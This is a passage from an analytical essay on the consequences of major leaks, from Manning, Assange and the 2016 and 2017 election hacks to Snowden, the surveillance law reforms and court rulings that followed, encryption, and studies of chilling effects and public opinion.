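The US government acted much more forcefully against leaks than against the conduct in the files. Agencies had widened access to each other's secrets after the 9/11 commission criticised them for sharing too little, so a junior analyst in Iraq could read cables from embassies around the world. After the leak, the State Department cut off SIPRNet users' access to its cable database. Davis and Meckel write that the government disabled copying to removable media on most of the network's terminals, and that software on the others reported every copy in real time.

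In October 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587. The order required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats, and it created a national task force to develop common standards. Under these programmes, agencies monitor how employees use classified computers and ask them to report on each other. This retrenchment lasted because a standing office and written standards do not depend on continued public interest in the leak.

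The government may also have influenced private companies. Roberts thought PayPal and others hardly needed political pressure to drop WikiLeaks. But Davis and Meckel quote a PayPal vice president who said the company acted after the State Department wrote a letter deeming the site's activities illegal, although no court had ruled on their legality.

### Manning, Assange and the position of publishers

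In 2013 a military judge convicted Manning of offences including violations of the Espionage Act and sentenced her to 35 years. Obama commuted most of the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May after seven years in custody. Even that shortened term is a strong deterrent to anyone considering a similar leak.

Obama's Justice Department had decided against prosecuting Assange, according to Fortune (2024). Under President Trump, prosecutors indicted him in 2018 and charged him with 17 counts under the Espionage Act the next year. *The detention and conviction of Julian Assange and their chilling effects* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) notes that he was the first publisher to face such charges. The Biden administration continued the case until June 2024, when he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison.

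Because Assange pleaded guilty, no appeal court decided whether the First Amendment's protection of the press covers a publisher who encourages a source to hand over secrets, so other judges don't have to follow the case. Prosecutors argued that Assange had gone far beyond journalism, partly because he had allegedly conspired with Manning to crack a Defense Department password.

In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024), however, Assange admitted conspiring to obtain and communicate national defence documents. Reporters who cover intelligence agencies often ask officials for documents that the officials are not allowed to share, and a future prosecutor could describe such a request in much the same terms. The Council of Europe's assembly called Assange a political prisoner and warned of a "dangerous chilling effect" on journalists and whistleblowers.

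No administration has charged The New York Times, which published many of the same documents. That restraint may continue, but reporters depend on it more than they did before 2019. The case counts against Pozen's forecast that the crackdown would fade, because prosecutions over the 2010 files continued under three presidents.

### Whether officials wrote less or classified more

The restrictions on SIPRNet look like the start of Assange's secrecy tax, because agencies cut back some of the information sharing they had adopted to prevent another 9/11. It is much less clear whether they then did their jobs worse, because they have little reason to publish evidence of missed warnings or slower decisions.

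In 2010 the political scientist Rob Farley predicted on Duck of Minerva that fewer people would be allowed to see military incident reports, and noted that fear of disclosure already led officials to shred meeting notes. Two years later, Davis and Meckel wrote that leaks cause political organisations to write less down. They cite the former German ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger but give no figures.

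Official counts of classification do not show a clear jump after the 2010 leaks. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors government secrecy, officials made about 225,000 decisions to classify new information in the year to September 2010 and about 127,000 in the following year. Decisions to classify documents that reused already classified information rose from about 77 million to 92 million, or 20%, a smaller increase than the 40% of the year before.

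Like the figures for the cables of the 1970s, these counts leave out whatever officials stopped writing down. Historians could learn more by comparing the length and frankness of cables from before and after 2010, once the government declassifies enough of the later ones.

### The Democratic emails of 2016

Manning was an insider who leaked her own government's files. In 2016, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and the email account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 DNC emails on 22 July, three days before the convention that nominated Clinton. It began releasing Podesta's emails on 7 October, within an hour of a damaging story about Donald Trump, and published more in batches until the election.

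Some of the emails deserved attention. DNC staff were supposed to be neutral between Clinton and her rival Bernie Sanders, but their messages showed hostility to him. The party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation within two days of their publication. Other emails showed that Donna Brazile, a CNN commentator, had passed questions to Clinton's campaign before CNN events, and the network cut its ties with her. In this narrow sense, the emails led to more accountability in a few months than the Iraq logs had in years.

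But American intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Russia had also collected material on some Republican targets without running a comparable disclosure campaign. Voters could therefore compare one party's private emails with the other's public statements, which was an unfair comparison even if every email was authentic. Leakers often have mixed motives, but Russia's government could also steal from both sides and choose what to withhold.

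Hintz reports that the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain refused to call such releases whistleblowing, and that James Ball, a former WikiLeaks activist, saw them as political strategy. Hintz still values WikiLeaks' archive, which he says had contained no known forgeries. But he thinks readers should examine the interests behind a leak as critically as they examine the press.

Publishing the 2016 emails constrained the Democratic Party but strengthened the Russian government, which was not accountable to American voters. In 2018 the United States charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the hacking, but they remained in Russia, where American authorities could not arrest them.

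Nobody can say with confidence whether the leaked emails changed the result. Trump's victory depended on about 78,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have mattered. But voters everywhere heard about the emails at the same time, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. In late October the FBI also announced that it was examining newly found emails related to its inquiry into Clinton's private server, and the effects of the two stories are hard to separate.

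### The Macron leak

France faced a similar operation the next year. On the evening of 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, someone posted about nine gigabytes of files from Macron's campaign. The campaign quickly announced that fake documents were mixed in with the real ones. At midnight a legal ban on campaigning began, and the election commission asked the media not to report the contents of the files. Le Monde said it would not publish the contents before the vote, partly because it had no time to check them. Macron won with 66% of the vote.

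The United States charged GRU officers in 2020 over hacking that included attempts on Macron's campaign, and France publicly blamed the GRU in 2025.

French restraint probably limited the spread of the files, but restraint was easier for French journalists than for American ones. The DNC emails came out more than three months before the election, far too long for editors to ignore them. Macron already led by about 20 points, and the files contained no major scandal. His victory is therefore weak evidence of how well the French approach would work in a close race.

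If the files had contained proof of serious fraud, the same silence would have kept it from voters until they had chosen a president, even if the source had been an honest campaign worker who found the evidence that week. Editors with more time can avoid this problem by checking the documents, reporting those that show wrongdoing, and telling readers who probably stole them and what the thief may have held back.

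## Snowden: surveillance law before and after 2013

Manning's files mostly concerned soldiers and diplomats abroad, and few of the people harmed could sue the US government. The surveillance that Snowden exposed reached almost everyone with a phone or an email account, including organisations with their own lawyers. Judges in several countries have since ruled on it, and parliaments have rewritten the laws governing it.

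Snowden first contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who found encrypted email too annoying to use. He then approached the film-maker Laura Poitras, who brought Greenwald in. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues write in *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) that NSA managers had ignored internal complaints about unlawful surveillance for years before he leaked, and that the FBI had acted against some of the people who complained. The first story appeared on 5 June 2013. American prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act that month, and he has lived in Russia since.

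### Phone records and internet messages

The first story reproduced a secret court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government demand things relevant to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and usually hears only the government. Since 2006 it had accepted that everybody's phone records were relevant, reasoning that the NSA needed the whole set to find a suspect's contacts.

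Analysts started with a suspicious phone number. They could look at the phones in contact with it, the contacts of those phones, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach 75 + 75² + 75³ numbers, or about 428,000.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers the content of messages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how it works. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures, which the surveillance court approves for up to a year. The government can then order communications companies to help it target foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a judge approving the individual targets.

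Snowden's files showed that the NSA used this law to get emails, chats and stored files from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others, under a programme called PRISM. The NSA also used the law to collect messages from internet cables. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get the American's messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant.

An earlier leak, published by The New York Times in December 2005, revealed that President Bush had let the NSA listen to some international calls without court orders. Congress responded in 2008 by legalising much of this surveillance under Section 702 and shielding the phone companies from lawsuits over their help.

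### Why earlier lawsuits had failed

American courts hear a case only if the plaintiff can show personal harm. In 2007 an appeals court threw out a challenge to Bush's programme because none of the plaintiffs could prove that the NSA had intercepted their own calls, and the government treated the proof as a state secret.

In February 2013, the Supreme Court took the same approach to Section 702 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups whose foreign contacts were likely targets, and some had paid to travel abroad rather than discuss sensitive matters by phone. The justices ruled five to four that their fears were too speculative.

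The government had told the court that defendants could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to notify them when using evidence from Section 702 surveillance. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when such surveillance had led them to their evidence. The Justice Department changed its policy after the leak and gave the first notice in October 2013. Such notices are still rare. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counts twelve criminal cases with a FISA notice from 2023 to 2025, none involving Section 702.

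Congress was not in a much better position. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. Both episodes fit Sagar's warning that Congress and the courts depend on the executive to tell them what it hides.

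### The end of bulk phone records

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer, so it could now use the Verizon order to prove that the NSA had its phone records. It sued within a week. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges reasoned that if every call record in the country is relevant to an investigation, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything. They did not decide whether the programme was also unconstitutional.

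Section 215 was due to expire less than a month later, which gave Congress a deadline. In June 2015 President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a particular suspect.

The replacement programme still brought in a lot of data. In 2018 the NSA received about 434 million call records under orders with only 11 targets. That year it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. According to ODNI, the agency suspended the programme in 2019 and deleted the remaining records, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

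The replacement had also produced little of value. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that it cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI useful new information only twice. In 2014 the board had found no case in which the original programme's bulk records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

Officials had defended the original programme partly by citing the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. In September 2020 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional. It upheld Moalin's conviction because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges added that the classified file did not support any impression officials may have given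 that the records were important to the case.

The leak constrained the government. It gave the ACLU the evidence it needed to sue, a court ruled against the programme, and Congress banned it. The ban has lasted for eleven years. The ACLU probably could not have won without the published order, since similar suits had failed for years.

However, the NSA gave up a programme it could easily spare, and a more useful one would have had stronger defenders. The government can also get personal data in other ways, such as buying it from data brokers, which some members of Congress want to stop. Even targeted requests can reach many people. According to ODNI, three orders for business records in 2025, with three targets, brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

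### Section 702 grows

The oversight board judged Section 702 much more favourably, finding in July 2014 that the core of the programme was lawful and had helped to stop terrorist plots. In January 2018 Congress renewed the law for six years. The renewal made agencies adopt rules for searching the collected messages, but required the FBI to get a warrant only in a narrow class of criminal cases.

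The surveillance court's opinions, which the government now publishes in redacted form, showed that the FBI had run hundreds of thousands of improper searches, including one for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In April 2024, a proposal to require warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212-212 vote. Congress then renewed the law for two years.

The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches but widened the law in other ways. It added drug trafficking to the subjects that agencies may investigate. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's first drug-related procedures because they did not protect Americans' information well enough. It approved an amended version in April.

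A more controversial change expanded who must help with surveillance. The law had applied to phone, email and similar companies, but it now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store messages. Congress exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and places that serve food. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that the real target was data centres, though officials have never formally confirmed this.

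The law's wording could cover the landlord of an office block, or a contractor who maintains its routers. Critics warned that coffee shops might also have to help the NSA, but the exemption for food businesses makes that unlikely. The Biden administration promised to use the new power only on the kind of business that had prompted it. According to CyberScoop, the Trump administration has made no such promise, and a clarifying amendment from Senator Mark Warner never became law.

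| Year | Foreign targets under Section 702 | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 246,073 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The drop in FBI searches may overstate the reformers' success because the count is incomplete. Justice Department inspectors found that FBI staff could use a filter to find people who had been in contact with a target and read their messages, and that the FBI did not log this as a search. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of these searches would probably have been allowed, but he conceded that no data exist to check this. The surveillance court reportedly ruled in 2026 that such filtering counts as a search when it concerns Americans. The government planned to appeal.

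Nobody disputes the rise in targets. There were 89,138 in 2013, the year of the leak, so the number has almost quadrupled.

### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

The two-year renewal ran out in April 2026. Five-year and 18-month extensions failed because some Republicans voted against them, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. The House then approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The two chambers could not agree on reforms, and the House passed another short extension by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

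A compromise on renewing Section 702 seemed close in early June. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that even Democrats close to the agencies refused to renew the law because they feared Pulte would misuse the information. The law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008.

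Surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Companies must still obey these orders or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. In 2008 the court enforced an order under an earlier surveillance law that had already expired.

The current approval expires on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Unless Congress acts, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted only 606 targets under orders with this kind of standard in 2025, so the agencies could not move all 349,823 targets under the current approval to individual orders. Two senior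 Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary", which would allow surveillance without a vote in Congress.

In November the Democrats won both chambers, and supporters of the law hurried to renew it before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that one plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Wyden, still in the Senate, said he had never felt so close to real reform. As of late November, Congress had not settled the matter.

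Section 702 became broader in law and much larger in use after the leak, but the leak probably made the law less secure. In December 2012, six months before the first Snowden story, the Senate renewed it for five years by 73 votes to 23 after a short debate. By 2026 its supporters struggled to get a 45-day extension. The law's expiry dates help explain the change, because they let opponents block a renewal even when they can't pass a reform.

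Snowden deserves only part of the credit for this. The FBI's misuse of the data came out mainly through official reviews and court opinions, and many Republicans turned against surveillance law after the FBI made serious errors in its applications to monitor a former Trump adviser. Pulte's appointment was the immediate cause of the lapse.

### Legalisation in Europe

Tréguer's "Snowden paradox" is that a scandal over mass surveillance ended with much more detailed legal permission for it, because governments wanted to protect their agencies from lawsuits. Straßburger goes further, claiming that lawmakers in various countries legalised surveillance that had been illegal, but gives no evidence for this and does not mention that Congress banned the bulk phone records programme.

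The main reply is that opponents can challenge published powers in court. Evidence from Britain supports both sides. In February 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints against British intelligence agencies ruled that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had been accessing NSA data unlawfully until late 2014, because the rules governing that access were secret. The government had disclosed some of these rules during the case, and the tribunal held that this made the access lawful from then on, so GCHQ did not have to change its conduct.

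The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 then put almost all of these powers into one law. It authorised bulk interception and bulk hacking, and let the government make internet companies keep a year's records of the sites each customer visits. It also required a senior judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister had signed them, a safeguard new to Britain. Ministers had tried to pass a law on internet records in 2012, before the Snowden leak, so they probably would have wanted the new powers without it. The judges' role owes more to the leak and the reviews that followed it.

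In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the older British system in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, a case that campaigners had based on Snowden's files. Unlike the US Supreme Court, it did not require them to prove that GCHQ had intercepted their messages. The court found that the system had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body approved the warrants. But it also held that bulk interception can be lawful if safeguards apply at every stage. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque objected that this opened the door to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

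Britain loosened its surveillance law again in 2024. Agencies can now use large sets of personal data under lighter rules if people would have little expectation of privacy in that data, and they can search internet records more freely for new suspects. Britain's bulk powers are better supervised than in 2013 but also easier to defend, because ministers can now cite an act of parliament and a European judgment that accept bulk interception in principle.

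In France, the constitutional court struck down the 2015 Intelligence Act's section on international surveillance because parliament had left too many rules to the government. Parliament passed a replacement within months. In 2016, after a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the same court struck down a 1991 provision that let agencies monitor radio and wireless signals with almost no oversight. Tréguer is a member of that group, so he has tried the remedy his critics recommend. The French cases changed some rules but did not stop the cable tapping, and France fits his paradox best.

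Germany provides the best evidence for the reply. Snowden's files, and a parliamentary inquiry that began in 2014, showed that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had helped the NSA search traffic passing through Germany. In 2016 parliament passed a law authorising the BND to monitor foreigners' communications from German soil. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged the law, and in May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down, ruling that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad. No American court has recognised an equivalent protection under the US constitution.

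Parliament passed a new law in 2021. It gave journalists and their sources more protection and created an independent council, staffed partly by judges, to approve surveillance in advance. It also limited the BND to 30% of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, which is extremely generous. The public text of the 2016 law made the court case possible, as predicted in the reply, but the case led mainly to better rules, and bulk surveillance continues.

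### Data transfers from Europe

European judges also put pressure on the United States through trade. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad only if it will have adequate protection there. Since 2000, the Safe Harbour scheme had let thousands of American companies receive Europeans' data. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data regulator that PRISM made Facebook's transfers unsafe. The regulator refused to investigate, so he went to court.

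In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour. The EU and the United States agreed on a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in July 2020. It found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in an American court. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer Europeans' data to the United States.

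These rulings led to concessions that foreigners had never had. In October 2022 President Biden ordered the agencies to keep surveillance proportionate for people of every nationality and set up a special court to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU approved a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, on that basis in July 2023. The court works in secret and tells complainants only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. Because it does not say which, they do not learn whether the agencies spied on them.

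The third scheme survived its first test in September 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. The General Court judged the scheme on the facts as they stood in 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the oversight board that the EU had relied on to check American compliance. The removals, in January 2025, left the board with one member. ODNI cites a September 2025 report from the board that found the agencies had updated their policies as required. But a board with one member is a weak guarantee, and a president can revoke Biden's order without Congress's approval.

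The lapse of Section 702 could affect this dispute. If Congress never renews it, one of the main reasons for the 2020 ruling will disappear. But if the president replaces it with an executive order, Europeans may end up with less protection, because the surveillance court would no longer review the rules.

The Schrems cases constrained US surveillance of foreigners more than American courts did. They worked because European judges could threaten the business of American companies, which gave those companies a strong reason to lobby Washington. The leak was essential because Schrems had no other good evidence about PRISM. Still, the cases produced only a limited right to complain, and the NSA kept the programme.

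### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to Google, the encrypted share of emails reaching Gmail from other services rose from 33% in 2013 to 61% in 2015. In the Firefox browser, encrypted connections made up less than 40% of page loads worldwide in 2015 and 81% in early 2020. Apple encrypted iPhones more thoroughly in 2014. In 2016, WhatsApp finished giving a billion users end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading their messages.

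Clapper complained in 2016 that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He attributed the figure to the NSA, which has not published the calculation. Some evidence supports a large effect. After the disclosures, Google accelerated its work to encrypt the links between its data centres, and in 2014 the body that sets internet standards declared pervasive monitoring an attack that engineers should design against.

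But encryption was already spreading. Gmail had used it by default since 2010, partly because criminals could read unencrypted traffic on public wifi. Work on Let's Encrypt, a service that gives websites free encryption certificates, began in 2012. Google later ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and browsers began to label unencrypted sites as insecure. Nobody can separate the leak's effect from these other causes, because there is no comparable internet without the leak. The leak probably brought encryption forward by some years, though the estimate of seven years is little more than a guess.

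Encryption probably affected cable tapping by GCHQ, the BND and the NSA the most, because a tapped cable yields much less when its traffic is encrypted. It affected PRISM much less, because Google can read most of the emails it stores and must hand them over when the government orders it to. Only end-to-end encryption prevents this, and even then the company may know who wrote to whom.

Governments have responded by hacking phones and computers directly and by pressuring companies. In early 2025 Britain used its 2016 act to order Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers in response.

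## How the public behaved and what it thought after leaks

Internet companies encrypted more of their customers' messages after the Snowden leak, and most customers did not have to do anything. The public's reaction matters because parliaments and courts act more readily when people read about an institution and object to it. But people who learn of mass surveillance also learn that somebody may be recording what they read. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of the consequences makes people give up lawful activities.

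### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a chilling effect on Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 English articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched terrorism keywords the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Readers viewed them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

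Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or 19%. That comparison ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leak and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the leak

β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the monthly change before the leak. "After" is 0 before the leak and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the sudden jump or fall at the leak. β₃ is how much the slope changes after the leak.

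Fighting in Gaza pushed views of the article on Hamas to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 in other months. Excluding that article, views of the others had been rising by 41,421 a month. They then dropped at once by 693,617, or 24%, and kept falling by about 26,000 a month until the data ended.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. Penney subtracted that drop and attributed the remaining fall of about ten points to the leak. He also compared the 30 terrorism articles that people had rated most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects.

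| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

The gap between the terrorism and security articles is only seven percentage points in this version. When Penney corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, the falls became 25% and 7%, a gap of 18 points. He also ran a separate regression for each group, and finding a significant fall in only one does not prove that the two groups differ.

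The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the article view counts cover only desktop computers. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could explain part of the long decline. But that shift should have affected the comparison articles too, and their trends did not change significantly after the leak.

### Google searches in eleven countries

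*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners during 2013. The terms came from the same government list, Google's most popular searches of the year and a list of embarrassing topics. Nearly 6,000 people recruited online each rated one term on measures such as how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or a friend. If the leak frightened people, searches for the terms rated riskier should have fallen relative to the rest.

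Searches fell by roughly 10% for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user into trouble with the government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. Few users seem to have switched search engines instead, since the privacy-focused DuckDuckGo still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Penney gives the fall as 5%, and StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes earlier results in which only American searches changed. It calls a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, so outsiders cannot count the missing searches. The threshold for "above-average risk" was also low, because the government's terms, which include "agriculture",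 scored only 1.62 out of 5 for likely trouble with the government.

### Whether other news caused the fall

Neither study can easily rule out the effects of other events. On 15 April 2013, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and on 22 May two men murdered a British soldier in a London street. Many people probably looked up terrorism after these attacks, and traffic would then have fallen in June as their interest faded, even without the leak.

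This would distort Penney's estimate in two ways. High views in April and May raise the level from which he measures the fall, and they also make the earlier trend look steeper, so later months seem further below it. His comparison with bridges and ports can't correct for this, because a bombing doesn't lead people to read about those topics. Penney's test for extreme months picked out only the two Gaza wars, but it could easily miss a moderate rise over several weeks.

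Marthews and Tucker have better replies. They argue that their search terms cover so many subjects that no other single story could have affected searches for all of them. They repeated the analysis with a June date in 2012 and found no fall, so the time of year is an unlikely cause. When they used only the five weeks before and after the first stories, the American result was almost as large. Controlling for the number of news stories about the NSA and Snowden made no difference.

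These checks still leave some doubt. There was no Boston bombing in 2012, and the five-week window begins less than three weeks after the attack and includes the London murder. The Google and Wikipedia studies also share a keyword list and a date, so the same event could have distorted both results. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (Liu, 2022) cites work by Xie, Johnson and Gomez suggesting no consistent chilling effect across Wikipedia's languages.

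A small chilling effect is still likely, because searches fell most for the terms people thought the government would dislike. Penney's estimate of 24% is probably much too high. In a later book chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker write that the debate can now move on from whether the effect exists to what to do about it, but evidence of this kind doesn't justify that confidence.

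How long the effect lasted is also an open question, as Penney acknowledges, because his data stop fourteen months after the leak. The million views of the Hamas article in July 2014 suggest that many people will read about a terrorist group when it is in the news. Penney thinks curiosity may have outweighed their fear, or the war may have attracted readers who had never been worried.

### Interest in privacy faded quickly

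*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) tested whether the Snowden leak mobilised people to learn more about surveillance and protect themselves against it. It used American data from the following thirty weeks, mostly from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches for the royal baby by 1.5 points in a day.

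Visits to web pages on surveillance more than tripled, but returned to normal by the fifth week. Tor, a free system that hides a user's location and browsing, gained at most 15,000 American users, and only for a few weeks. News coverage didn't fade in the same way, so people lost interest while the press was still reporting on new surveillance programmes.

Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* found that Google searches about the NSA had dropped to about a fifth of their peak by the spring of 2014, but were still roughly twice as common as before the Snowden leak.

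People described themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 87% of American adults had heard of the surveillance programmes, and about a third of those said they had changed their habits, some by avoiding certain words online or talking face to face more often. In November 2013, 28% of the members who answered a survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, said they had censored themselves. The most worried writers may have been the most likely to answer, but self-censorship by writers would still matter.

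### Opinion polls on surveillance and Snowden

American opinion turned against the surveillance programmes at first. In a Pew poll from July 2013, 50% approved of them and 44% disapproved, but by January 2014, 53% disapproved. That month, 45% said Snowden's leak had served the public interest and 43% said it had harmed it. Among people under 30, 57% said it had served the public interest. Even so, a majority of Americans wanted the government to prosecute him.

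Party loyalty explains some of these views. In January 2006, soon after the press revealed President Bush's warrantless wiretapping, a poll by ABC News and The Washington Post found that 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats considered it acceptable. In June 2013, with Obama in office, Pew found that 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the NSA's tracking of phone records. The two questions described different programmes, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why Democrats became the more accepting party, and many people seem to have responded more to who was president than to the surveillance itself.

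Terrorist attacks also changed opinion. In July 2013, 47% of Americans told Pew they worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, while 35% worried more that the policies had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28% worried more that the policies had gone too far and 56% that they had not gone far enough.

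In the longer run, support for surveillance fell. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked in polls whether the government should read emails between people outside the United States without a warrant. Between 2011 and 2021, the share in favour fell from 47% to 27%, and the share against rose from 30% to 46%. Snowden's leaks probably contributed, but so did a decade without another attack on the scale of 2001, and Republicans' anger at the FBI.

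### Trust and redistribution after leaks about money

The best evidence on trust comes from Spain. On 31 January 2013, El País published secret accounts that appeared to record undeclared payments to leaders of the governing People's Party. The accounts were attributed to Luis Bárcenas, a former party treasurer. The European Social Survey, a large academic poll, was already interviewing people across the country, so *The corrosive effect of corruption on trust in politicians* (Ares and Hernández, 2017) could compare people who answered just before the story with people who answered just after.

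Since nobody chose an interview date because of the scandal, the two groups should have been similar. The comparison could still be biased if, for example, interviewers reached retired people first and busy workers later. Ares and Hernández found that trust in politicians fell substantially, most of all in the first days. Supporters of the governing party reacted like everyone else, so partisans do not always excuse their own side.

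In Spain, lower trust did not remove anyone from office by itself. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy stayed in power for another five years, until he lost a confidence vote in June 2018, a week after a court found that his party had profited from a kickback scheme and kept parallel accounts. But in Iceland, public anger over the Panama Papers was enough to bring down a prime minister in two days.

The Panama Papers also changed opinion on economic policy. Ait Bihi Ouali's *Effects of signalling tax evasion on redistribution and voting preferences* used a survey that follows the same British households over time and another from 22 European countries. Statements in favour of redistributing wealth became 2% to 3.3% more common after the leak. The change was larger among people on low incomes and people on the right, who may have been less supportive to begin with. Voting intentions shifted moderately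 towards the left.

*The Panama papers have further undermined our trust in institutions*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warns that such scandals also damage citizens' trust in each other. It relies on earlier research and did not measure the effect of this leak. Distrust of all officials could make people oppose giving the state more money to redistribute, but the European results suggest that, on average, anger at tax evaders outweighed any such effect.

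### How exposure can help a surveillance agency

A surveillance programme can't frighten people who have never heard of it, but once a leak makes it public, some may avoid sensitive subjects or keep away from the agency's critics. The Intercept (2016) describes Americans who gave up supporting journalism they believed in because they feared the government would monitor their donations. A leak can therefore give an agency influence over the public that it did not have before and may never have wanted.

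How much this protects the agency depends on who is deterred. If a tenth fewer people read about dirty bombs, the NSA is barely less accountable. People also read more about surveillance for a while after the leak, and Preibusch found that views of Wikipedia's article on it rose by 75%. Accountability would suffer much more if an official who had seen evidence of an illegal programme decided not to call a reporter because the phone company would log the call, and page-view counts would not show that.

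Penney hoped that his findings would help people challenge surveillance in court, where judges had dismissed fear of it as speculative. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015. An appeals court upheld the case's dismissal in 2021 because a trial would have exposed state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

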